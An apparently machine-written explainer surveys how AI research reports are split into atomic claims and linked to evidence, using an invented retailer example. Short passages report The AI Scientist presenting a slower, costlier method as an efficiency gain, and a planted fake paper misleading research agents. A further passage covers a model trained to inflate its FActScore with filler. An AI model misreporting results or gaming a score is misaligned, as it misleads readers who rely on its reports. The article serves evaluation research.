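# Atomic claims linked to evidence in AI-generated reports

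## What is an atomic claim, and what does it mean to link one to evidence?

A deep research report is a long, cited report that an AI agent writes after searching and reading many sources. Such a report is easier to check if it is broken into atomic claims and each claim is linked to its evidence. An atomic claim makes one assertion that a reader can judge supported or unsupported without relying on the rest of the report. The evidence may be a passage in a source, a computation on data, or something the agent observed while it worked, such as what a web page said on a given day.

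An agent can finish a report in minutes. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that a careful reader's main work is then to trace which passage supports which sentence, what the agent ignored, and where the sources conflict. The paper calls an agent auditable if an independent reviewer can check its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, using only the report, a structured record of its evidence and the cited sources. Taken literally, that standard gets harder to meet as agents get faster, so it is more sensible to compare the effort of checking with the effort of redoing the research by hand.

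In one of their cases, The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up as papers, was asked to make neural network training more efficient. Its method raised accuracy but used 23% more computation and took 18% longer to run. The paper still presented the result as improved training efficiency. Outside evaluators spent hours rereading the code and working through the logs to establish what had happened. The logs listed everything that ran but did not record why the system treated higher accuracy as evidence of efficiency.

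### Four claims about a box

An invented case will serve for the definitions. A retailer changes the box for one of its products on 1 July. Later that summer the retailer's agent reports on why more customers are sending the product back, and the report makes four claims:

- (a) Returns rose from 4.0% to 5.2% after the packaging change. The agent computed this from the orders table.
- (b) The new box is 20% thinner. The figure comes from a notice the supplier sent.
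- (c) The product page still showed the old box on 3 July. The agent opened the page that day and kept a screenshot.
- (d) The thinner box therefore caused the rise. The agent inferred this.

Most writers would put (b) and (c) into one sentence, but a reader couldn't give that sentence a single verdict if the supplier's figure held up and the screenshot didn't. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem in biographies that ChatGPT wrote at the time. The average sentence contained 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. *FACTSCORE* therefore breaks a text into short sentences that each contain one piece of information, and defines the text's factual precision as the share of these that a chosen source supports.

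A claim must also make sense outside its paragraph if a reader is to judge it by itself. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) requires a "standalone proposition", a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret knowing only the time of utterance. "He was 25 years old" fails because the reader can't tell who "he" is, and "George Harrison was 25 years old" fails because it doesn't say when. "George Harrison was 25 years old when the album *Wonderwall Music* came out" passes. Rewriting a claim in this way is called decontextualisation. Claim (a) needs it because it doesn't specify the product, the months or the change.

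An evidence link is a recorded connection from a claim to the passage, computation or observation that the agent offers to support it. When the evidence is a passage, Rashkin and colleagues test the link by asking whether an ordinary reader would agree that, "according to" the passage, the claim is true. This is close to asking whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that, on an ordinary reading, the claim must be true if the passage is true.

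Whether evidence supports a claim on an ordinary reading depends heavily on the background knowledge the reader brings. For example, the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, support the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes only if the reader can add, knows that these films make up the trilogy, and assumes that all three figures refer to the theatrical editions. Two careful people can disagree about how much background knowledge to allow.

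Evidence can fail to entail a claim without contradicting it. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for finding unsupported statements in model output, labels each component of a claim as entailed, contradicted or neutral, and counts the whole claim as supported only if the document entails every component. A supplier's notice that gives the new box's weight but not its thickness is neutral on (b). A notice that gives a figure of 10% contradicts it. Claim (b) is unsupported in both cases, but the reader should look for a better source in the first and correct the report in the second.

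Claims (a) and (c) have no passage to quote, but a rule from software is useful here. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026), a tool that tracks what coding agents assert about code, accepts as evidence only what the tool observed, never what the agent stated. For the claim "The tests pass", the evidence is the command that ran, its exit code, a fingerprint of the full output, the output's size and the run's duration. A run that fails stays in the record as a failed claim.

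These details are part of a claim's provenance, the record of where a claim or data item came from and how it was produced. *PROV-Overview* (2013), which introduces a standard from W3C, the web's main standards body, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a thing, which can be used to assess its quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

A claim can be traced to its source and still be wrong. In *VeriGraph*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a data-analysis agent with a command, *bind*, that attaches a sentence to a computed value. The command accepts only values that exist in the running program, so every sentence attached this way leads back to a real computation. The agent can still misdescribe the value, and Jin and colleagues say explicitly that the check enforces provenance, not semantic truth. If the 5.2% in the retailer's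 data covered exchanges as well as returns, *bind* would still attach the sentence "returns rose to 5.2%" to it.

### Linked, supported, true

People often confuse three questions about a claim: whether it has a link to evidence, whether that evidence supports it, and whether it is true. Rasheed and colleagues distinguish the first two as coverage (whether a reader can trace the claim to a source) and soundness (whether the source entails the claim).

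AI models are now better at linking to real pages than at linking to pages that support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models. For those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model. Despite its name, the second measure, Fact Check, tests only whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the page is right. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, found the same gap in 4,649 citations to records that exist. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the sentence they were attached to, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% led to the wrong paper, though a second judge model put that last figure at 10.6%. The many partly supported sentences are a reason to split sentences into separate claims, since readers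 can't tell from "partly supported" which part has support.

Sometimes "supported" only means "linked". *ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) describes a system that controls which claims an AI-assisted research project may put into its paper, and reports that the system cut the rate of unsupported claims by 63% relative to an unstructured prompt. The counting script classed a claim as supported if it found a trace to evidence. The reduction is therefore in claims without links, and it doesn't show how many of the linked files support their claims.

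Whether a source supports a claim is also a separate question from whether the claim is true. Min and colleagues deliberately judged each statement against a source that users trust, in their case Wikipedia, rather than asking whether it was universally true. Rashkin and colleagues likewise leave the quality of the source to a separate assessment.

That assessment can matter a lot. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added one misleading document to the material that research agents could retrieve. By default, it was a fake research paper from a prestigious-looking institution. An average of 54.7% of reports adopted the document's false conclusion, compared with none when the document was absent. A checker (a program that judges whether evidence supports a claim) could compare such a conclusion with the planted paper and correctly find support.

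A claim can also be correct when the evidence cited for it is weak. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited published statements that a language model, shrunk to reduce running costs, performs as well as the original. It checked whether the reported test was large enough to detect the difference described as negligible. It didn't call any of the statements false, and it judged several very probably correct despite the weak tests behind them.

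Claim (b) can go wrong in either way. If the agent links it to the supplier's notice for a different box, the notice doesn't support the claim, though the claim may still be true. The claim can also be linked to the right notice and fully supported but false, as it would be if the notice gives 20% but the factory thinned the board by only 12%.

*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing deep research reports, instructs its checker to return one status for the citation and another for the fact. Only sources that the report cited count towards the citation status. A source that the checker finds afterwards may settle the fact, but it can't change the citation status. A page that won't load counts as missing material, never as a contradiction. When Wu and colleagues audited the results, however, they still found cases in which the evaluation lowered a score because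 a source was inaccessible.

### What a claim record holds

For the retailer's report, a system might keep these records:

| Claim | Wording | Type | Evidence | Place in the report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The share of the product's orders that customers returned rose from 4.0% in June to 5.2% in July, after the box change of 1 July. | Computation | Query on the orders table, with its output and the table's version; the date of the change | Findings, sentence 1 | Supported |
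| (b) | The product's box since 1 July is 20% thinner than the previous one. | Source passage | The sentence in the supplier's notice | Findings, sentence 2 | Supported; thickness not measured |
| (c) | The product page showed the old box on 3 July. | Observation | Screenshot, with time and page address | Findings, sentence 3 | Supported |
| (d) | The thinner box caused the rise in returns. | Inference | None of its own; claims (a) to (c) and a warrant | Conclusion, sentence 1 | Undecided |

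A claim's type determines what evidence it needs. Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) use four types in *ScientistOne*, an automated research system. A citation claim needs a real work whose content matches the description of it, and a numerical claim needs a recorded output. A methodological claim must match the code. A conclusion must follow from other claims by verifiable reasoning. Claims (a), (b) and (d) fit these types easily enough, but (c) doesn't clearly fit any of them. Meng and colleagues say their list isn't exhaustive, and they name qualitative observations among the things that are harder to check automatically.

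Recording a claim's wording and its place in the report helps prevent mistakes. Wu and colleagues store a claim's conditions beside its statement, or "none stated" if the report gives none, so that a figure for one product in two particular months isn't mistaken for a figure for the whole shop. Each claim is also stored with the identifiers of the report passages it came from. If the summary and the body of the retailer's report both contain (a), the record holds one claim with two places, and the repetition doesn't count as a second reason to believe it.

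A claim's status can change over time. Xia and Wang mark a claim as planned, admitted, blocked, contradicted or forbidden, and they keep the contradicted ones. One of their claims was that two auditing methods agreed 100% of the time, until a pilot run produced a disagreement. In Assay, an accepted claim becomes stale as soon as the code it covers, or anything that code depends on, changes. Claim (a) could also become stale if a late batch of returns reached the orders table. Claim (c) is safer because its wording specifies the day.

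### The claim with no evidence of its own

The agent inferred (d) from other claims, not directly from a document, query or screenshot. A step like this, from one or more claims to a new one, is called an inference link. Jin and colleagues give it its own command, *infer*, which takes the premises, a note of the reasoning and the conclusion.

Wu and colleagues also record whether the premises in a step support, qualify or rebut the conclusion, or are only listed together in a summary. They note whether each supporting premise is necessary or only contributes, and whether the report states the connection or the program reconstructed it. For (d), the word "therefore" states the connection. Claims (a) and (b) are necessary, since without a rise there is nothing to explain, and without a thinner box this explanation fails. Claim (c) only contributes, by showing that the listing hadn't changed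 by 3 July, so a new photograph can't account for returns from the first days of the month.

The step also needs a warrant, the general assumption that makes a piece of evidence count in favour of a claim. Here the warrant is roughly that thinner boxes protect goods less, customers return damaged goods, and nothing else relevant changed between June and July. None of this is in the orders table, the notice or the screenshot. Without it, the first three claims don't entail (d). If returns climb every July, for example, all three can be true while (d) is false.

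Claim (d) is also a small synthesis claim, meaning that it combines or interprets several findings and appears in none of them alone. *ScholarStack* (2026), a system that stores research material for AI agents, records an interpretation of several papers in three parts: the interpretation itself, its scope, and the cited facts, each marked as supporting, opposing or limiting it. A record of (d) in that form could include evidence against it, such as a finding that returns of products in unchanged boxes also rose in July.

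*ProCARE* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a system that automates studies of patient records, is stricter. Each factual claim needs a certificate that ties it to a result file, the code that produced the file, the study plan, the description of the data and any assumptions made. A separate check then compares the claim's wording with the kind of analysis behind it. A descriptive analysis may support a claim of association, but not a causal claim unless the study also has the design assumptions and validations that causal claims require. Under that rule, the retailer's agent could report that returns rose after the box became thinner, but it would have to delete (d) or rewrite it as a limitation.

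## How is a report broken into claims, and how small should each one be?

The four claims about the box came ready-made. In a real report they would sit inside a paragraph, something like this:

> Packaging is always a gamble. After the switch to the new box on 1 July, returns rose from 4.0% to 5.2%. It is 20% thinner than the old one, and the product page still showed that one on 3 July. The thinner box therefore caused the rise.

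Decomposition means splitting a report into atomic claims. Most current systems prompt a language model to do this. Across systems, the prompts cover five steps: selecting the checkable sentences, resolving ambiguity, splitting the sentences into claims, rewording each claim so it makes sense on its own (decontextualisation), and removing duplicates. The order varies, and some systems do several steps at once.

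### From paragraph to claims

The selection step drops statements that nobody could check, such as "Packaging is always a gamble." *Nomad* (2026), an autonomous research system, keeps a statement only if it contains specific facts such as numbers, dates or names, makes a claim about the real world, and should have a source.

Rules like this can discard too much. The last sentence of the paragraph, claim (d), is its main conclusion, but it contains no number, date or name. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately discard such sentences because they are grading how well models cite video and audio, and don't want to penalise a model for leaving a reasoning step uncited. That is fair for grading citations, but a reader given the resulting list would see the figures and the screenshot but not the inference. *Peerify* (2026),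 a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews, also filters out speculative statements, so a more cautious (d), with "may have caused", would probably be removed too. For a reader, it is better to keep inferences and label them as such.

A claim can also be ambiguous. "Returns rose from 4.0% to 5.2%" could refer to a share of orders or of revenue, measured weekly or monthly. If the rest of the report makes the meaning clear, the model can write it into the claim. Otherwise it shouldn't guess, because the reader would then check a claim that the report never made. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries in Google's search results, instructs its model to keep a vague claim equally vague or omit it. For example, if a summary mentions a vote "next month" and the model can't determine which month that is, it must not name one.

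Splitting turns the paragraph's third sentence into claims (b) and (c). *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026), a tool that tests and repairs decompositions, parses each claim's grammar to check whether it still contains more than one assertion. It flags joined clauses that each have a subject and a verb, but not joined nouns such as "Paris and Berlin". On a hand-checked sample of 200 claims, this test had a false-positive rate of 4%, compared with 19% for a simple search for words such as "and" and "because".

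Splitting a sentence also makes it unclear which citation belongs to which claim. Wan and colleagues assign all of a sentence's citations to every claim taken from it. Under that rule, (b) and (c) would each be linked to both the supplier's notice and the screenshot, and half of those links would be irrelevant.

Claim (b) still begins with "It", so it needs decontextualising. Tran and colleagues do this after splitting the sentence. In their example, a sentence about Albert Einstein's theory and his Nobel Prize yields a second claim that begins with "He", and the program replaces the pronoun with his name. They also check that every name, date and number in the original sentence survives, but a detail passes if it appears in any one of the claims. The Einstein sentence got a full score on that check while its second claim still said "He", and only a separate check for self-contained claims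 caught the problem. A missing month would be harder to catch. If "July" stayed in the claim about the box but disappeared from the claim about the 5.2%, the survival check would pass, and there would be no pronoun to show that something was missing.

The last step removes repeats. Tran and colleagues treat two claims as duplicates if their score for similarity in meaning reaches 0.92. This is risky for claims that contain figures. "Customers returned 4.0% of the product's June orders" and "Customers returned 5.2% of the product's July orders" are worded so similarly that they could be merged by mistake. Testing for entailment is safer here because neither claim follows from the other.

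### FActScore and its assumptions

Scoring a text by small units of content comes from research on summaries. In 2004 Nenkova and Passonneau broke human-written summaries into "summary content units" and scored a new summary by the units it contained, giving more weight to units that more of the human writers had included. Min and colleagues describe the atomic facts in FActScore (2023) as similar to these units, but FActScore uses them to measure whether a text's content is supported rather than whether the text includes what it should.

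For a text $y$ with a list of atomic facts $A_y$, and a knowledge source $C$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if it doesn't, so $f(y)$ is the text's factual precision. If the source supports claims (a), (b) and (c) but not (d), the retailer's report scores 0.75. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it doesn't refuse to answer. When human annotators applied the measure to biographies in 2023, ChatGPT scored 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

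The formula rests on three assumptions, all of which Min and colleagues state:

- Whether the source supports a fact is beyond debate.
- Every fact has the same weight.
- Pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these fit the assumptions reasonably well, though not perfectly. Of 30 unsupported PerplexityAI statements they examined, five were subjective and one came from a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself. A deep research report fits the assumptions much less well because it draws on many sources that may disagree. Weighting all its claims equally also makes the date of the box change count as much as the cause of the returns.

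The score also depends on which models do the splitting and the checking. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced the original commercial models with open ones and rescored the same biographies from ten language models. The ranking matched that of the main original setup, but GPT-4's score fell from 73.1 to 50.1 and ChatGPT's from 71.6 to 46.5. A factual precision of 70% therefore means little unless the reader knows how the text was split and what checked the claims.

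### What later methods changed

FActScore extracts every statement as a claim, which works for biographies because they consist almost entirely of facts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) examines longer answers to open questions, which mix facts with advice, examples and figures of speech. One answer compared betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero cape. A method that extracts everything turns this comparison into a claim, finds no support for it and lowers the answer's score.

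VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses a larger unit, which is one event or state together with "all necessary modifiers", such as its time and place. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" therefore stays a single claim, and it passes only if the checker finds support for the founder, the year and the place. To make each claim understandable on its own, VeriScore gives the model up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, so that the model can resolve pronouns as it extracts.

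It also penalises short answers, which FActScore doesn't. If a response $r$ contains $|A|$ claims, of which $S$ have support, then

$$P = \frac{S}{|A|}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $K$ is the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that kind of task. A response with nine supported claims out of ten has a precision of 0.9. If $K$ is 20, its recall is 0.45 and its final score is 0.6. VeriScore is still in use: *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a study of how to make long answers more factual, takes it as its main measure and runs it on GPT-5.

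Song and colleagues asked three people to compare VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, another 2024 method, which reuses FActScore's splitting prompt. The raters preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgements. The claims they disliked included "3.2 is a number" and a series of four that started with "Longwood House is a place" and added a little more detail each time. The result is less general than it looks, because the raters were choosing the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore aims for, and the comparison left out SAFE's own step for removing irrelevant claims.

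Claimify, the method in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), handles selection, disambiguation and extraction in separate stages. It labels sentences "Cannot be disambiguated" when it can't determine their meaning, so the failure is visible instead of hidden in a fluent but wrong rewrite.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argued for a different size of claim, the "molecular fact", which can be fully understood on its own but includes as little extra detail as possible. These requirements conflict because each detail that helps a claim stand alone could also be wrong. For example, "The box is 20% thinner" needs to name the product, but it doesn't need the supplier's address.

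*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) added a step for the relations between parts of a sentence. The model first finds the checkable part and decontextualises it. It then lists any relations the meaning depends on, such as cause, time, comparison, negation or who said what, before splitting the sentence. Listing them first protects words like "after" in claim (a), which a splitter can easily lose.

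### Three ways to split claim (a)

A system could leave (a) as it is: the share of the product's orders that customers returned rose from 4.0% in June to 5.2% in July, after the box change of 1 July. Suppose that the orders table confirms both rates, but the warehouse used up its old boxes first and didn't ship the new one until 12 July. If the checker rejects the claim, the reader can't tell that both rates are correct. If the checker finds the two rates and passes the claim, the reader doesn't see that the date is wrong. The error is serious because customers were still getting the old box for the first eleven days of July.

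A system could also cut (a) as finely as possible:

- Returns rose.
- The rate was 4.0%.
- The rate was 5.2%.
- There was a box change.
- The change was on 1 July.

The date now has its own verdict, but the other claims no longer state the conditions that made them true. The 5.2% holds for one product in one month. It may be false when checked against the figures for the whole shop, and a lenient checker may accept a 5.2% from somewhere else. "Returns rose" would be true even if they had risen in March.

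A middle course works better:

- Customers returned 4.0% of the product's June orders.
- Customers returned 5.2% of the product's July orders.
- The retailer began shipping the product in the new box on 1 July.

Each of these claims can fail by itself, and each keeps its conditions. The reader can tell from the figures and dates that there was a rise and that it came after the change. The late switch would show up as one failed claim out of three. So a claim is worth splitting if its parts could get different verdicts, but the split goes too far if it separates a figure from the product, month or comparison it describes. As long as all three parts hold, keeping them in one record loses nothing.

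Some sentences can't be divided because any fragment would be a different and weaker claim. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct rather than political disagreements.

### Does splitting help a checker?

Many fact-checking systems split a text into claims, look for evidence for each, judge each one and combine the verdicts. *MiniCheck* (2024), an early test of whether splitting is worthwhile, found that it made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers. Each claim contained two to four atomic facts, so splitting made checking two to four times as expensive.

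*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024), the most detailed study, compared checkers on whole texts and on the same texts after splitting. The table gives some of the results in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported texts that the checker passes and the share of unsupported texts that it catches. Guessing scores about 50.

| Checker | Texts | Unsplit | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
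|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck | Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck | ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

AlignScore, the weakest of these checkers, gained a little from the finest split. MiniCheck lost almost nine points on the short Wikipedia claims. FActScore's method, which produced the most pieces, performed worst in the other three rows.

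Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let $A(k)$ be a checker's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. On the whole text it achieves roughly

$$A(k_o)(1 - e_r)$$

where $k_o$ is the complexity of the original and $e_r$ is the chance that a search returns misleading evidence. After splitting it achieves

$$A(k_d)(1 - E_d)(1 - E_r)$$

The pieces are simpler, so $A(k_d)$ is higher than $A(k_o)$. But splitting can introduce errors ($E_d$), and search errors accumulate over the pieces ($E_r$). In an invented example, noise is 3% for the whole text and 10% in total after splitting. A weak checker whose accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.90 on simpler claims improves from 0.68 to 0.81 overall. A strong checker whose accuracy rises only from 0.92 to 0.95 drops from 0.89 to 0.86 overall. Hu and colleagues didn't measure the two kinds of noise separately, so the formula explains the pattern but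 can't predict the best claim size for a given checker.

One experiment varied claim size directly by joining one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and having GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of pieces. Performance was measured by F1, which combines precision and recall. For single sentences, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 unsplit to 0.85 with nine pieces. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 unsplit to 0.73 with six pieces, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of pieces was never higher than the number of sentences, so the best-performing pieces were far coarser than FActScore's atomic facts.

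Splitting sentences into smaller claims can reduce accuracy even when no search is involved. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) used a task in which a model decides whether one short sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. GPT-4o was right 88.5% of the time on whole sentences and 81.9% when a rule combined its verdicts on the pieces. All six models tested were less accurate when they judged pieces. Some of the pieces were nonsense. For example, from a sentence about a man who "sweeps up", the splitter produced "The thing being swept is up".

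The evidence given with each claim also affects how well a checker performs. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 claims and asked annotators to mark the passages in news articles relevant to each one. A model that judged the rumours whole reached an F1 of 0.564. When it was also given the separate claims, each with its own passages and correct verdict, F1 rose to 0.627. When it was given the correct verdicts but the full set of articles under every claim, F1 was 0.587, a gain that could be due to chance.

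The 0.627 overstates the benefit of decomposition, because the model was given the correct verdict for every part. With matched passages but no verdicts, it reached only 0.549, slightly worse than with no splitting. With verdicts predicted by a model, it reached 0.596 using matched passages and 0.434 using repeated articles. Matched evidence therefore seems to limit the damage from wrong verdicts, but it isn't enough by itself to make splitting useful. On MMM-Fact, a dataset that had neither matched passages nor verdicts, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

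Another approach is to split text into the pieces the checker handles best. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that checkers don't do best on the finest pieces and introduced a small model trained to decide when to split further. Magomere and colleagues trained the splitter itself. They rewarded it for correct format, for pieces that led MiniCheck to the right verdict, and for passing a quality checklist. Across six test settings, it reached an F1 of 71.8 with 8.1 claims per text, compared with 65.5 for FActScore's prompt with 22.9 claims and 69.8 for VeriScore's with 8.3. When they rewarded only format and the right verdict, the splitter made fewer, coarser pieces, and on one unfamiliar dataset it did worse than before training.

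That is good evidence that how a text is split matters, but the comparison has no unsplit condition, so it can't show that splitting beats not splitting. The closest to an unsplit condition is the 2025 method, which averaged only 1.7 pieces per text. On long Bing Chat answers, it recognised 94% of the supported ones but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones. As in the coarse version of claim (a), but on a larger scale, one false statement among many true ones goes unnoticed.

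Most of these experiments test whether a checker reaches the right verdict on a whole text. Someone reading the retailer's report wants to know which part is wrong, and a single verdict can't show that, however accurate it is. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant to that reader. Its methods flag doubtful parts of an answer by generating several answers to the same question and measuring how well these agree with each part. Scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. Small claims can still help readers find errors, even though strong checkers may gain little from them when judging a whole text.

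### How good are the splits?

Hu and colleagues examined cases in which a checker judged the whole text correctly but made a mistake after it was split into claims. They found four kinds of splitting error: omitted context (including causal or comparative links between parts), vague references, redundant fragments, and changed meaning. FActScore was especially prone to fragments, and VeriScore to omissions. From a passage on the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, FActScore produced the nearly useless "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", while VeriScore left out the factors altogether. Many of these errors can be fixed. When GPT-4o reviewed FActScore's splits for the four kinds of error and revised them, balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0.

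In 2023, models already split text into claims much as people did. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared ChatGPT's splits with human ones for 277 sentences. The number of claims was the same for 211 of them, and ChatGPT usually produced more claims for the rest.

A more recent hand check comes from *VetScore* (2026), a system that checks long answers to veterinary questions. Of 120 randomly chosen segments, 11 were split into claims incorrectly. The meaning had shifted slightly in five, the split was incomplete in three, a reference was unresolved in two, and one contained an uninformative claim. None had invented claims or omissions. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores of those segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 over the whole sample. These errors barely affect the average score, but a reader who relies on one of the five claims whose meaning shifted gets a verdict on something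 the report didn't quite assert.

Omissions can be far more common with a small model. *Peerify* compared several models at extracting claims from peer reviews. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 of 0.915 and o4-mini 0.895, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached only 0.707. Its precision was 0.889, so most of the gap was in recall, and the two figures imply that it missed roughly four claims in ten. *Peerify* used the small model anyway, because extraction takes many calls and the larger models cost more. That may be acceptable for a benchmark, which can still test checkers on the claims it has. It would be dangerous in a tool for readers, because a missed claim never gets a verdict and, unlike a badly worded one, doesn't appear on the list where someone might notice the problem.

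Magomere and colleagues had three members of their team rate sets of claims without knowing which method had produced each set. FActScore's claims were as complete as the best of the others but scored close to zero for uniqueness, because so many of them overlapped. Some were trivially true, such as the claim that 12 February 2025 is a date.

### Padding the score

Overlapping and trivial claims waste a checker's time and distort factual precision. If (d) is the only unsupported claim in the retailer's report, factual precision is three out of four, or 75%. If the agent restates (a) five more times and nothing removes the repeats, the score rises to eight out of nine, or 89%, even though the report is no more reliable.

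Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, showed that obvious or repeated statements can greatly raise a biography's FActScore. They trained one version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and another to repeat easy facts. The model's normal biographies scored 54.0%, the obvious ones 83.0% and the repetitive ones 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a model from 2019 that knew very little about the people, reached 82.2% with obvious statements. In another test, they put false statements into good biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals.

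Their remedy, Core, is a filter between the splitting and the checking. It starts from a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" or "X breathes". Each claim $c$ then gets a weight

$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H)$$

where $H$ is that list and $P$ is a model's estimate of how likely the claim is, given the list. A claim that is almost certain anyway has a weight near zero, and a surprising one has a large weight. Core selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set entails another. It also requires that the original text entail at least a chosen share of the selected claims, in case the splitter made some up. Only the selected claims go to the checker.

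In the retailer's report, the five restatements of (a) entail one another, so the filter would keep only one. "The product comes in a box" would get almost no weight, and a stricter setting that Jiang and colleagues used in their experiments removes such claims entirely. With the filter, Mistral's normal biographies scored 49.6%, the obvious ones 36.2% and the repetitive ones 21.9%. GPT-2's obvious biographies fell to 0.7%.

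Jiang and colleagues warn that Core won't stop every trick and that it depends on the models that judge entailment and likelihood. Its weights also measure surprise rather than importance. The claim that the new box is purple would be more surprising than the claim that it is made of cardboard, but neither helps to explain the returns. Users can supply a different weighting, which for a report on returns would have to reflect how much each claim matters to the conclusion.

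## How is a claim tied to a source passage, and how often does the source support it?

Claim (b), that the new box is 20% thinner, needs a link to the sentence in the supplier's notice that gives the figure. An agent can add the link while writing the claim or look for support afterwards.

### Citing while writing, and citing afterwards

A model that cites while writing usually has numbered passages in its prompt and adds a passage's number to each sentence. A program that adds citations afterwards searches for passages relevant to each claim in the finished text and attaches those that seem to support it. Some of these programs also correct the text. *A Survey of Large Language Models Attribution* (2023) describes an early one, RARR, which edits whatever its search can't support and keeps the rest as close to the original as possible.

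Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, mostly using one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They report a trade-off between correct citations and wide coverage. On FEVER, a set of short factual claims, citing while writing scored 94% for correctness and 27% for coverage, while citing afterwards scored 75% and 74%. But on ALCE, a set of open questions, citing afterwards scored higher on both correctness (42% to 21%) and coverage (75% to 37%), and on scientific papers the two methods were about equal. The evidence for the trade-off therefore comes mainly from FEVER. It is also unclear what "coverage" measured. The paper defines it almost exactly as it defines recall, but recall is part of the correctness score, which could not be 94% if recall were 27%.

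Access to documents made a larger and more consistent difference than timing. *MagTrace* (2026) tests an agent that extracts findings about magnetic materials from physics papers. It scores citations on whether the cited paper exists, is eligible and supports the claim. A model that cited from memory scored 0.425. A single search raised the score to 0.812, and the full agent reached 0.867.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a cited passage supports the claim (correctness) from whether the model relied on that passage to make the claim (faithfulness). Up to 57% of citations in the paper's test were unfaithful, although readers naturally assume that a model that cites while writing took the claim from the cited passage.

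Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more tightly controlled version on models with 7 billion parameters. They gave a model five passages and a question, copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited, and asked again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the researchers added the four words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Between 9% and 15% of citations moved to the altered passage on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and 3% did on a set of web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers were no less prone to this.

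van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of the model's internal state between the runs to see which parts changed its decision to cite. Much depended on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's state at the moment it produced the answer mattered less than they had expected. Both experiments used small models and mostly short factual questions, so the rates may not carry over to current research agents.

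Citing afterwards has a related fault, which is that the search looks for a passage that fits the claim, whatever the claim was based on. If the retailer's agent had remembered the 20% from a different product, a later search might turn up a trade article about thinner boxes and make the claim look researched. Searches that match words can also return a passage that contradicts the claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple word-matching search to propose a better passage when a citation fails, but runs the checker on the new passage before moving the link.

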